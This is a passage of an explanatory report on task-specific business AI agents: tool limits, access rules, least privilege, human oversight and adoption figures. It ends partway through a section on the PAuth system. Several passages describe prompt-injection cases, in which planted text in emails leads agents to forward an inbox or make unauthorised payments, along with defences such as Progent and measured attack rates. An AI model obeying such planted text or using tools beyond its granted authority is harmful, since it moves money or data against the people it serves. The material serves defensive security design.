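# Task-specific AI agents in business: tool limits, safety and human oversight

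## What is a task-specific enterprise agent?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model works in a loop, choosing and using other software to complete a task. A task-specific agent is one that a company sets up for a single defined job, such as answering support requests, negotiating with suppliers or processing invoices, with a fixed set of software tools. Many of these agents take unreviewed actions, which take effect before any person has checked them. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, 2026) cites a forecast by the market research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The forecast is about product features and doesn't cover how many companies switch them on.

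Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent, and Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) decline to pick one in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agent products. The companies that build the models agree on the main point, that the model directs the work. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots because their models answer questions without controlling a workflow. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* similarly contrasts an agent with a fixed script.

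Real business agents are often close to that line. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use, and 16 of them had set the sequence of steps in advance. One team's agent handles insurance approvals for clinicians. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the model can vary only how it completes each step.

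### The parts of an agent

A company might use an agent to process invoices from its suppliers. Such an agent usually consists of a model, written instructions, tools, credentials, and a loop that joins them.

The model takes in text and produces text, which may be a message to a person or a request to use a tool. The company writes the model's instructions once, also as text. They describe the job, the steps to follow and the business rules that apply, and the software includes them in the model's input on every run. About half of the deployed agents in a survey by Pan and colleagues had instructions of under 500 tokens, less than a page of English, though a few had more than 10,000.

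The invoice agent has four tools. It can read an invoice, look up the matching purchase order and delivery record, schedule a payment, or escalate the case to a clerk. It has no tool for creating a supplier or changing a supplier's bank details.

Credentials are the account and keys an agent uses to access other systems. In an accounting system, for example, the account's permissions determine which records the agent can open or alter. OpenAI's list of core components (model, tools, instructions) leaves credentials out, but in a company, two agents with the same model, instructions and tools can have access to very different records because their credentials differ. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with five other national security and cyber security agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings when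 it needed only those of the person asking. Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that nobody give an agent more authority than they hold themselves.

The loop works like this:

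1. An invoice arrives by email, and the surrounding program sends the model its instructions, a description of the four tools and a note that a new invoice is waiting.
2. The model produces a tool call, a short structured request that names one tool and supplies its inputs.
3. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model.
4. The model produces another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, an error occurs or the run reaches a limit on the number of turns.

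The model never touches the accounting system directly. It produces a request, and other software either carries the request out or refuses it.

The loop lets an agent adjust when it hits an error, whereas a script with no branch for that error would stop. In an example from Anthropic, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it asks the employee whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, reads the policy, and continues.

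### Three senses of "narrow"

Calling an agent narrow can mean that it has a narrow job description, a narrow set of tools, or a model trained for one task. Most business agents are narrow only in the first two senses and run on a general-purpose model.

In the sample code in OpenAI's guide, a technical support agent, a sales agent and an order management agent differ only in their names, instructions and tools. Each has a sentence of instructions and one or two tools, and the code specifies no separate model for any of them.

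Pan and colleagues' interviews with 20 teams support this. Fourteen teams used off-the-shelf models with no further training, and 17 used closed models from commercial developers; ten named Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. Only five teams fine-tuned a model (trained it further on examples from their own field), and four of those five ran it alongside an off-the-shelf one. Two teams saw no need for fine-tuning because the general model already did the job, and others disliked having to repeat it each time the developer released a new version. Fine-tuning was more common where speed mattered, and three of the four teams with a strict limit on response time had done it.

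The 2025 interviews covered only twenty teams, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so they cannot give a reliable percentage for business at large. The agent index shows a similar pattern, with nearly all of its 30 products depending on GPT, Claude or Google's Gemini models. But Staufer and colleagues left out agents built for a single field, so their index covers task-specific agents only indirectly, by including 13 enterprise platforms that companies use to build them.

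The three senses limit different things. A job description limits what the company asks the agent to do, while the agent's tools and their credentials limit what it can bring about. Specialised training might limit what the model is able to do, but fine-tuning starts from a general model and need not remove its other abilities. The model behind the invoice agent can presumably also write code and draft contracts, but that output reaches the accounting system only if the agent has a tool to put it there.

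The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of how narrow it is. IMDA points out that an agent whose main tool is a computer and browser can take any action a person could take with them. If the invoice agent's only tool were a browser logged in as the finance manager, it would have most of the finance manager's powers.

### Reading, changing and undoing

OpenAI distinguishes data tools, which retrieve information, from action tools, which update records or send messages. An agent that can only read a database may still disclose what it has read, but it cannot damage the database. One team in the interviews kept its agent read-only for this kind of reason. The agent investigates faults in live software and writes reports, and engineers make the changes.

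Among actions that change something, the next distinction is whether anyone can undo them. IMDA compares an agent that books meetings, which can rebook them after a mistake, with one that sends emails to outsiders. It also classes payments as irreversible, along with permanent deletion of data, and warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it sets off an obligation such as a contract. Reversibility can run out with time, as it does for the invoice agent's payments:

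| Tool | What it does | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice | Reads | Nothing to undo |
| Look up order and delivery record | Reads | Nothing to undo |
| Schedule payment | Adds a payment to the queue | Yes, until the bank sends the money |
| Escalate | Puts the case in a clerk's queue | Yes |

After the bank has sent the money, the company has to ask the supplier for it back.

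### Company policy and access rules

Here, company policy means the written business rules in the agent's instructions, such as "Pay an invoice only if it matches the order and the delivery." The model reads these rules as text and usually follows them, but it can misread a rule, miss a case where it applies, or break it. An access rule is a condition on a tool call that software outside the model enforces, whatever the model outputs. If the payment tool rejects any amount above $10,000, a $12,000 payment cannot go through that tool, regardless of the invoice's wording or any error by the model.

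Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain the difference in terms of guarantees. Training a model never to do something gives an assurance that holds with some probability, which depends on the inputs and context. Conventional security relies on components that behave the same way every time. In their example, a safeguard correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. It would let through about ten of a thousand forbidden requests, and an attacker who can search for wordings that work will do better than that average.

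For this reason, IMDA advises companies to block a tool in software, so that the agent cannot call it, instead of instructing the agent not to use it (see the section on tool limits for how companies set and enforce such rules). One weakness of access rules is that somebody has to state the condition exactly. A $10,000 cap does not stop a wrong payment of $9,000. An instruction such as "query anything that looks unusual for this supplier" covers more cases but is hard to turn into a condition that software can check. IMDA accepts that safeguards based on a model can work best where fixed rules cannot capture the risk. A company will normally want both, and it should be clear about which of its rules are enforced by software and which depend on a model's judgment.

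The invoice agent cannot create suppliers or change bank details, because it has no tool for either and its account lacks the permission. The payment tool pays only suppliers already on file, into the bank account on file. Company policy also requires the agent to match each invoice before paying it, but compliance depends only on how the model interprets its instructions.

### Where people come in

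A person can enter the process at several points. Approval means that a person permits an action before it takes effect. Live monitoring means that a person watches the run and can interrupt it. Later review means that a person checks all or a sample of the actions that have already taken effect. Escalation means that the agent stops and passes the case to a person.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. A company can write that decision into software as an access rule. Escalation is often weaker than such a rule because it depends on the model identifying cases that need a person, so it is as uncertain as company policy. The section on human review covers which actions to send to a person and how well people check them.

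In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The index by Staufer and colleagues includes six products, all enterprise platforms, whose agents can start on an event such as a new email and run to the end with no human involvement. The survey covers how particular teams ran their agents, while the index covers what products allow. A low step count does not guarantee close supervision, since the invoice agent needs only three tool calls to schedule a payment.

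### Two invoices

The agent's job is based on the three-way match, an accounting control much older than AI. A company compares the supplier's invoice with its own purchase order and delivery record, and pays only if all three agree. The University of Texas at El Paso (UTEP)'s *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that the order shows what the university ordered and at what price, the receiving document shows what arrived, and the invoice shows what the supplier is charging. According to Averkamp's *What is the three-way match?*, the purpose is to avoid paying an incorrect and perhaps fraudulent invoice. The control is strong because the documents come from different sources. A supplier can write any invoice it likes, but the buyer writes the order, and under the procedure in Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches*, the person who will use the goods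 signs for their receipt.

Suppose the company has ordered 40 chairs at $150 each. The warehouse has recorded the arrival of 40 chairs, and the supplier's invoice is for $6,000. The agent's first tool call reads the invoice and returns the supplier's name, the order number, the quantity and the total. The second fetches the order and the delivery record. All three documents show 40 chairs, and the prices on the order and invoice match, so the model makes a third call to schedule a payment of $6,000 to that supplier. The accounting system takes the bank details from its own file, and the run ends. No one has looked at the invoice, so the payment is an unreviewed action. The company can cancel it until the bank sends the money.

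Comparing the numbers did not require AI. An internal audit checklist from the University of Toledo includes the question of whether ordinary computer routines approve invoices for payment when the three sets of data match exactly. Before the comparison, the model can read invoices in whatever layout suppliers use and recognise that "task chair, blk" is the order's "office chair, black". Afterwards, it can explain a discrepancy to the clerk who has to resolve it.

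If the warehouse has instead recorded 36 chairs and the invoice is still for $6,000, the agent makes the same first two tool calls but finds that the documents disagree. Its instructions require escalation, so it passes the case to a clerk with a note that the invoice includes four chairs, worth $600, that are not in the delivery record. The clerk then has to find out whether the chairs are on a later truck, the warehouse miscounted or the supplier overcharged. At UTEP, a mismatch of this kind stops payment until someone resolves it, perhaps with a revised invoice, a credit memo or a change to the order.

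The difference between company policy and an access rule could also cost the company money on the second invoice. If the model overlooks the shortfall and calls the payment tool, the tool will accept the call because the supplier is on file and only the model's instructions require the match. The company could instead have the accounting system run the match and refuse any payment that fails it. The mistaken call would then return an error, and the $600 would stay in the account, provided that the system takes its figures from the documents rather than the model's copy of them.

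## What do these agents do in customer support, procurement and finance?

In customer support, agents answer questions, look up orders and arrange refunds. In procurement, they negotiate prices and payment terms with suppliers, and in finance, they match records and prepare payments or claims. Companies usually report how many conversations or negotiations their agents handle, or how much money they save. None of the company figures below include the number of actions that took effect before a person checked them, so they are better evidence of how much work the agents do than of how closely people supervise it.

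### Customer support

A typical support agent can search the company's help articles and look up a customer's order or account. Some can also issue a refund or cancel an order. The agent's replies reach the customer at once, and staff usually see a conversation only if the agent escalates it or the customer asks for a person.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay for purchases later, launched its support assistant in early 2024. According to Chain Store Age, the assistant's tasks included refunds, returns, cancellations, payment disputes and invoice errors. In its first month it had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, though customers could still choose to talk to a person. Handling a refund might mean granting it, which would move money without human review, or only filing a request for an employee to approve. The number of conversations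 doesn't show which of these the assistant did.

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). The 853 is an estimate of workload, so wrong answers would not necessarily lower it and might raise it if customers had to write in again.

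Six months earlier, Siemiatkowski had partly reversed the policy of replacing support staff with AI. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that cost had played too large a part in Klarna's decisions and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began hiring freelance support agents, and PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes his promise that "there will be always a human if you want". The freelancers were only for the company's outsourcing division, however, and a spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was still not replacing other employees who left. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna reported that its company-wide headcount was 49% lower than in late 2022.

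The evidence on quality is mixed. Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction after the launch and later rated the assistant "on-par" with human agents. Kate Leggett, an industry analyst quoted by CX Dive, described complaints about generic answers and an inability to handle more complicated questions. Both accounts could be true. If the assistant gets the easy questions and human agents get the hard ones, equal satisfaction scores don't mean the assistant would do as well as they would on the same questions.

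Salesforce, a business software company, sells Agentforce, a platform for building agents, and runs one such agent on its own help site. The agent answers from the site's existing articles and data. Semjonova reports in *What Is Coming Next for Salesforce’s Infamous Help Portal?* that about 90% of its conversations are with people who have not logged in. The agent therefore usually doesn't know who is asking, and in those conversations it presumably answers questions without human review but doesn't change accounts. Salesforce planned to put the agent inside the software its customers use, where it would know who the user was and could draw on their data.

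Salesforce has published several figures for the share of conversations this agent resolves. The middle row below comes from company text reproduced in The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Announces Pre-Packaged Agentforce Help Agent with Pay-Per-Resolution Pricing Model*, and the last row comes from Salesforce's website.

| When | Conversations | Share resolved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 3.3 million | 62% | Semjonova |
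| Mid-2026 | 4.3 million | 70% | The Agile Brand Guide |
| Latest (undated) | Over 5 million | Over 63% | Salesforce |

These percentages do not form a trend. If the last two both covered every conversation since launch, the agent would have resolved only about a fifth of the most recent 700,000. More likely, the period or the definition changed.

An agent's resolution rate depends heavily on how "resolution" is defined. In early 2026, Salesforce calculated its rate from an optional survey at the end of the conversation that asked whether the agent had solved the problem. It counted abandoned conversations and hand-offs to a person separately. Salesforce charges customers who buy the agent $2 per resolution, and nothing if the user escalates or leaves negative feedback, according to CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard*. By that description,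 a conversation could count as a resolution if the user accepts a wrong answer and leaves without complaint. CX Today advises buyers to ask how many cases reopen and how often customers come back with the same issue.

The hand-off figures are also hard to reconcile. In an earlier interview with VentureBeat, Salesforce executives put the hand-off rate at about 5%, and one described the vast majority of the other 95% as solved. But Semjonova reports that 1.9 million of the 3.3 million conversations, or 58%, went to humans. That would leave at most 42% for the agent to resolve alone, well below the 62% in the same article. At least one of these figures must measure something different from what it is labeled as measuring.

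Salesforce also reversed two decisions that had made the agent harder to avoid. It had discouraged hand-offs to people, but made them easier after customers became frustrated that the agent kept trying to help when they had asked for a person. Then in September 2025 it removed the search box from its help site, so users had to ask the agent instead. Only 1.7% of visits had involved a search, but users objected that the agent was slower and less reliable, and Salesforce restored search about seven weeks later. The company has not reversed its staff cuts in the same way. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that the support workforce had fallen from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, as HR Dive reported, and that satisfaction scores had held steady.

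Smaller organisations report similar results. According to CX Today's *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams*, the college savings provider Florida Prepaid has a voice agent that handles 75% of calls in business hours and all calls after hours. The after-hours figure may reflect the lack of staff on duty as much as the agent's ability.

A company can evidently save a lot of clerical time with an AI tool while its staff still make the decisions. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, advisers decide who gets a discount code. Issuing one used to mean clicking through about 15 screens over ten minutes, but advisers now type a request to an AI tool, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Handling time per case fell by 64%.

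### Procurement

Procurement agents negotiate mainly with suppliers that human buyers don't have time to deal with. In an interview with Procurement Magazine (2026), the negotiation software company Pactum accepts that strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgment. But it argues that procurement teams lack the capacity to negotiate with most suppliers, so they never do.

Walmart is Pactum's best-known customer. Pactum's software negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at the same time and saved an average of 3%, according to 2023 company figures in FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Deals took days instead of weeks, and about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator. Walmart was still using Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (July 2026), but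 the savings figure is now three years old.

The 2,000 counts negotiations under way at once, so it does not show how many ended in agreement. The meaning of the 3% depends on what would have happened without the agent. If nobody had been negotiating with these suppliers, it measures the gain over keeping the old terms, and a skilled buyer might have obtained more. That buyer would also have cost more, and on a small contract the added cost might have exceeded the extra saving.

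The buying company sets the agent's rules, thresholds and conditions for escalation. Suppose a company normally pays a supplier after 30 days. It might let the agent offer payment after 10 days in return for a discount of at least 2%. If the supplier offers 2.5%, the agent can accept, which saves the company $2,500 on $100,000 of purchases. If the supplier offers 1%, the agent can make another proposal or pass the case to a human buyer. Pactum's *Capture savings* suggests starting with a pilot of about 150 negotiations.

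Such an agent needs supplier contacts, a way to exchange messages and a way to record an agreement, but not access to the company's bank account. The most consequential action it can take without review is accepting terms, which may create an obligation that the company can't cancel on its own. If the 2% minimum is only company policy and not an access rule, the agent could accept less from a persistent supplier.

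Pactum is also extending this work to supplier payments. An early version of another product invites suppliers to accept payment by the buyer's virtual card, or moves them from one card provider to another. A separate provider supplies the cards.

### Finance

Finance agents process invoices, reconcile accounts and prepare claims. Reconciliation means checking one set of records against another, such as a company's ledger against its bank statement. An agent needs only read access to compare the records. It needs more access to correct the ledger or send a payment, and a company has the most reason to reserve those steps for a person. Like the invoice agent in the previous section, it could act alone when the records match and pass any difference to a clerk.

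Klarna's assistant does some finance work, such as handling payment disputes and invoice errors, but it deals with customers rather than working in an accounts department. Klarna's published totals combine these cases with ordinary questions. The evidence for finance is weaker than for support because none of the company figures here measures how accurately a named company's agent pays invoices or reconciles accounts.

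Pan and colleagues give more detail about review in an anonymous case, the agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. A second model scores its confidence in each response. Experts check the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. This saves expert time, but a mistake with a high score reaches the experts only if it falls in the sample. The nurses who use the agent may still notice it.

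Mistakes in this work can also go unnoticed for a long time. The team learns of some only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. A support customer can complain within minutes of getting a useless answer, but an overpaid supplier may have little reason to mention it.

Of the 69 deployed systems that Pan and colleagues could classify by field, 44% were in finance and banking. A system could belong to several fields, and a bank's support chatbot could count as finance, so the figure doesn't mean that 44% of agents process invoices or handle payments.

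### How closely did people supervise agents in 2025?

Pan and colleagues collected data between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, and they based their main results on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so each result is based on fewer answers.

| Result | Systems | What the question asked |
|---|---|---|
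| 68% ran for at most ten steps before human intervention | 60 | How many steps can run before the system needs input from its user? |
| 74% used human evaluation | 31 | Which methods give the team confidence in the quality of the output? |
| 92.5% mainly served people | 67 | Who or what uses the system directly? |

In the survey, the "user" could be a customer, so the result about ten steps doesn't measure review by the company. A customer who types an order number, for example, gives the agent input but doesn't check its work. Nearly half of the systems (47%) ran for no more than four steps.

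According to the study's summary, 74% of systems depend primarily on human evaluation. But respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also used a model to judge the output, while 42% used fixed rules. Human evaluation included expert review and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, some of which could happen before launch, so the 74% is not the share of agents whose actions need a person's approval.

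The agents mainly served employees in 52% of systems and outside customers in 40%. Pan and colleagues argue that human users make direct oversight possible. This argument is more convincing for employees, who often know the subject and share the company's interest in a correct result, than for customers, who don't share that interest when, for example, they receive too large a refund.

The interviews give better evidence of human approval. Several teams had the agent recommend an action and an expert carry it out. Even agents for outside customers typically supported specialists who made the final check. Some companies released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there had milder consequences and someone could correct them.

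Teams accepted less capable agents in exchange for more control mainly because they could not otherwise make the agents reliable enough. Of the 29 respondents who answered, 38% ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top challenge, while 17% chose compliance and user trust. Correctness problems grew as tasks became more complex, and outside programming the teams had few quick ways to detect them. Automated tests can check a coding agent's work, but no equivalent test shows whether an employee received the right advice about a benefits problem. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no standard set of tasks with known answers, but a team can limit the damage from an agent's errors even if it can't measure how often they occur.

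Six teams allowed the agent only to read, and three kept it in a test environment separate from live systems. Agents that dealt with outsiders often had to follow a fixed sequence of actions, use a restricted set of documents and get approval at critical steps. These restrictions have drawbacks, since a read-only agent can diagnose a fault but cannot repair it, and a fixed sequence may not suit an unusual case. Prototypes and research systems had more freedom, and when the researchers included them, the typical number of steps before human input rose.

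The need for speed seldom ruled out human review. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that did not need to answer in real time. Seven of those 15 involved human review. If an agent does an hour of an employee's work in five minutes, it can wait for approval and still save time.

The sample has several biases. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, with a few in Europe, and company policy affected who could take part. Pan and colleagues distributed the survey through professional networks, an online course and events connected with the University of California, Berkeley. The main results also exclude agents that companies had already retired, so they can't be used to estimate how often deployments fail. Pan and colleagues caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice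 is.

### Adoption in 2026

Later figures cover far more activity but give less information about supervision. In the quarter it reported in December 2026, Salesforce counted 7.2 billion tasks by its AI agents and features, compared with 4 billion under a restated measure for an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). The total combines agents with other AI features and does not distinguish reading a record from changing one. Salesforce says tens of thousands of customers use Agentforce and most start with customer service. The product's annual recurring revenue had reached $1.2 billion by the spring, up 205% in a year. CX Today treats that growth as a sign of spending, not proof that customers' problems stayed solved.

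Gartner's 40% figure for the end of 2026 is still a forecast, made in August 2025. Salesforce (2026), which sells agents, repeated it in a company update in May, but that doesn't confirm it. Measuring what agents do without approval would require records of individual actions. Anthropic has used such records to study how much autonomy people give its agents (see the section on human review).

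## How are the limits on an agent's tools set and enforced?

A company limits an agent through the list of tools it provides, the permissions of the account behind those tools, and access rules on individual tool calls. The usual aim is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The principle is much older than AI, and organisations rarely achieve it even for ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

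### One refund, from request to log entry

Suppose a retailer has a support agent that can look up an order, issue a refund or escalate to an employee. A signed-in customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived cracked, and the agent looks up the order and decides to refund it. The refund then goes through these steps:

1. The model produces a tool call that names the refund tool and supplies an order number and an amount, $40.
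2. The surrounding program adds the agent's credentials, so the refund service knows which agent is calling.
3. The program also adds the customer's account number, which it takes from the login session.
4. The refund service checks whether this agent may issue refunds for this customer at all.
5. The service checks the arguments, which are the values in the call. It looks up who placed the order and compares the amount with the limit.
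6. If both checks pass, the service sends $40 to the card that paid for the lamp.
7. The service returns a short result to the model, such as a confirmation number.
8. The service writes a log entry.

As with the invoice agent, the model only makes the request (step 1). If a check fails, the model gets an error message and can explain the problem to the customer or escalate it.

If the model supplied the account number in step 3, a customer could claim in the chat to be somebody else, and the service would compare the order with the wrong account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, warns about access checks that rely on facts from the model they are meant to control.

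Microsoft (2026) recommends that the log record the agent's identity, the role and permissions it used, the record it opened or changed, the action, the user it acted for and the time. Each entry also needs an identifier that links the model's request to what happened in the other systems. A log of the model's replies alone would show that the agent told a customer about a refund, but not who authorised it or whether the money moved. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

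Many agents lack the checks in steps 4 and 5. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent-building frameworks it audited let developers choose which tools an agent has but did not check permission for each call by default. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), only nine of 35 developers had put access controls on their agents' data and tools. An agent with a refund tool can refund any amount on any order unless the developer or the refund service adds the missing checks.

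### Whose permissions does the agent use?

An agent can act under its own account or under the permissions of the person it works for.

If the agent has its own account, the company can give it less access than any employee and shut it off without locking anyone out. But the account has to cover every customer the agent might serve, so its permissions alone will not stop the agent from giving one customer a refund for another customer's order. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists a related mistake in its guidance. If the program doesn't pass on the user's identity, other services cannot apply that user's limits, and every call runs with the agent's full permissions. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy problem" for cases where a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has no right to that authority.

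An agent that runs with a user's permissions can reach only what that user can reach, so it cannot open the payroll file for an employee who lacks access to it. Companies often set this up through OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access your account. This limit is weak because a user usually has far more access than one task needs. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a programmer connects an agent to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, using an older type of access token. The agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every project the programmer can open. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs only two read-only tools in that project.

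The refund agent needs the company's authority to send money, because customers cannot make payments from the retailer's bank account. It also needs the customer's identity, which determines whose orders it can refund.

Mixed arrangements cause trouble when nobody writes down which permissions apply. Microsoft describes investigations that stall because the logs show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call or under what role. Like IMDA, it recommends that each agent have its own identity, and it also recommends a written purpose and a named human owner. Surapani and colleagues report that Amazon's Bedrock Agents puts each call through an access check and that the log can attribute the call to the agent's role, but it doesn't identify the person who made the request.

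### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues define least privilege at five levels. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

| Level | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | No tool for changing a customer's card details |
| Invocation | Whether this step needs the tool | No refund before the agent has looked up the order |
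| Argument | Which values a call may contain | At most $50, on the customer's own order |
| Data | How much information returns to the model | Item, price and delivery date, but no card number |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | A sub-agent that examines photos cannot issue refunds |

The first two levels matter partly because models often pick a broader tool than they need (see the section on whether agents stay within their job). *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) treats showing an agent a tool as temporarily giving it authority. The software described in the paper hides a high-risk tool until the task requires it and a trusted step has authorised its use. For example, an email agent cannot see the tool for sending messages until it has a confirmed recipient.

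Iyer and Babu tested this against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the model mistakes it for instructions. With seven models, planted text could no longer trigger the hidden tools, and agents still completed the tasks that legitimately needed them. But the protection failed when the planted text could forge the authorisation, for instance by making the software record a recipient as confirmed. Once a tool is visible, the agent can also still call it with a wrong amount or recipient, so limits at the argument level are necessary too.

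Limits can apply to the data a model receives, since it cannot disclose a card number it never received. But even if each lookup is limited separately, an assistant that can read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out a relationship that none of them reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the work they reviewed that limits what an agent learns by combining permitted lookups.

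A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts for part of a task. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, where one email contains text requesting a payment. The main agent hands the request to a finance sub-agent but doesn't pass on the read-only limit, and the payment tool accepts the sub-agent's valid credential and makes the payment. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that addresses this by setting the maximum permissions for the whole task before the agent has read any outside text. Sub-agents get their permissions from within that maximum.

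### Fixed permissions and permissions that change during a run

Most companies set an agent's permissions once. According to Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, business agents typically hold every credential their role might need, whatever the task. An administrator can read and test fixed permissions before launch, and no model helps choose them. Fixed permissions also suit narrow jobs fairly well, because an agent with only three tools has less unused access. Even so, the agent keeps access that some tasks don't need, such as the ability to issue refunds when a customer only asks when a parcel will arrive.

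Fixed permissions also tend to grow. In one pattern Microsoft describes, a team gives an agent a read-only role and later wants it to fix the problems it finds. The team then grants broader access than it intended instead of designing a new role.

The alternative is to start with few permissions and change them during the run. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed. AWS recommends credentials that expire automatically and limits that tighten when the agent handles sensitive data. Microsoft advises companies to keep the agent's identity stable and put an expiry date on the extra permissions, since temporary access otherwise becomes permanent.

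Working out which permissions a task needs is difficult. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, another site for software projects. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent no longer needs to write on the page. The system could clear the agent's memory and choose new permissions, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the agent keeps its memory, text from the web page might influence which permissions it gets next.

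Asking a person to approve every addition is an imperfect solution. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but a person who approves nearly every request may miss an unreasonable one. The next two systems are designed to ask for approval less often.

### Progent: rules that can only shrink without approval

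*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a set of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments. A rule for the lamp might allow the refund tool when the order number is 8841 and the amount is at most $50. Progent applies the rules that forbid calls first, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, by default it returns an error with the reason, so the agent can try something else.

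Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them. It produces the first set from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material. After each tool call, the model decides whether the rules might need to change, without seeing the result of the call, which might contain planted text. If it decides they might, it reads the result and proposes new rules.

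The proposal could still reflect a planted instruction, so Progent compares the old and new rules using a solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof. If *A(P)* is the set of all tool calls that rule set *P* allows, a new rule set *P′* is a narrowing when

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*.

A change to an agent's rules is a narrowing if every call the new rules allow was already allowed under the old ones. Narrowings take effect automatically. If the new rules allow even one additional call, the change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions.

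Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes an expansion that adds tools to read email and post messages. When the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", the rules are narrowed to allow messages only to that name. One of the emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model follows them and proposes allowing the agent to send email, the solver detects an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

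The main tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

These results are limited evidence about the solver, because every expansion was approved automatically in the main tests, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not restrict the agent at all. Most of the protection came from the rules that the model wrote at the start, which reduced successful attacks to 2.5% without any later changes. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

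The main tests also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was easy to fool. Against Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. The proportional reduction is similar, but from a much lower starting rate.

Shi and colleagues give no figure for the added time or money, but the design requires one extra model call before the run and at least one more after each tool call. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. A Progent condition can refer only to the arguments of the current call, so it cannot express a refund limit such as "$100 in 30 days". The refund service has to keep that total itself.

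### PAuth: permissions derived from the request

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, a system that treats the user's request as the grant of permission. An ordinary OAuth permission might let an agent transfer money without specifying how much or to whom. PAuth permits only the calls the request implies, with their exact values.

Their main example is a user who wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, provided that the balance is over $1,000. PAuth works as follows:

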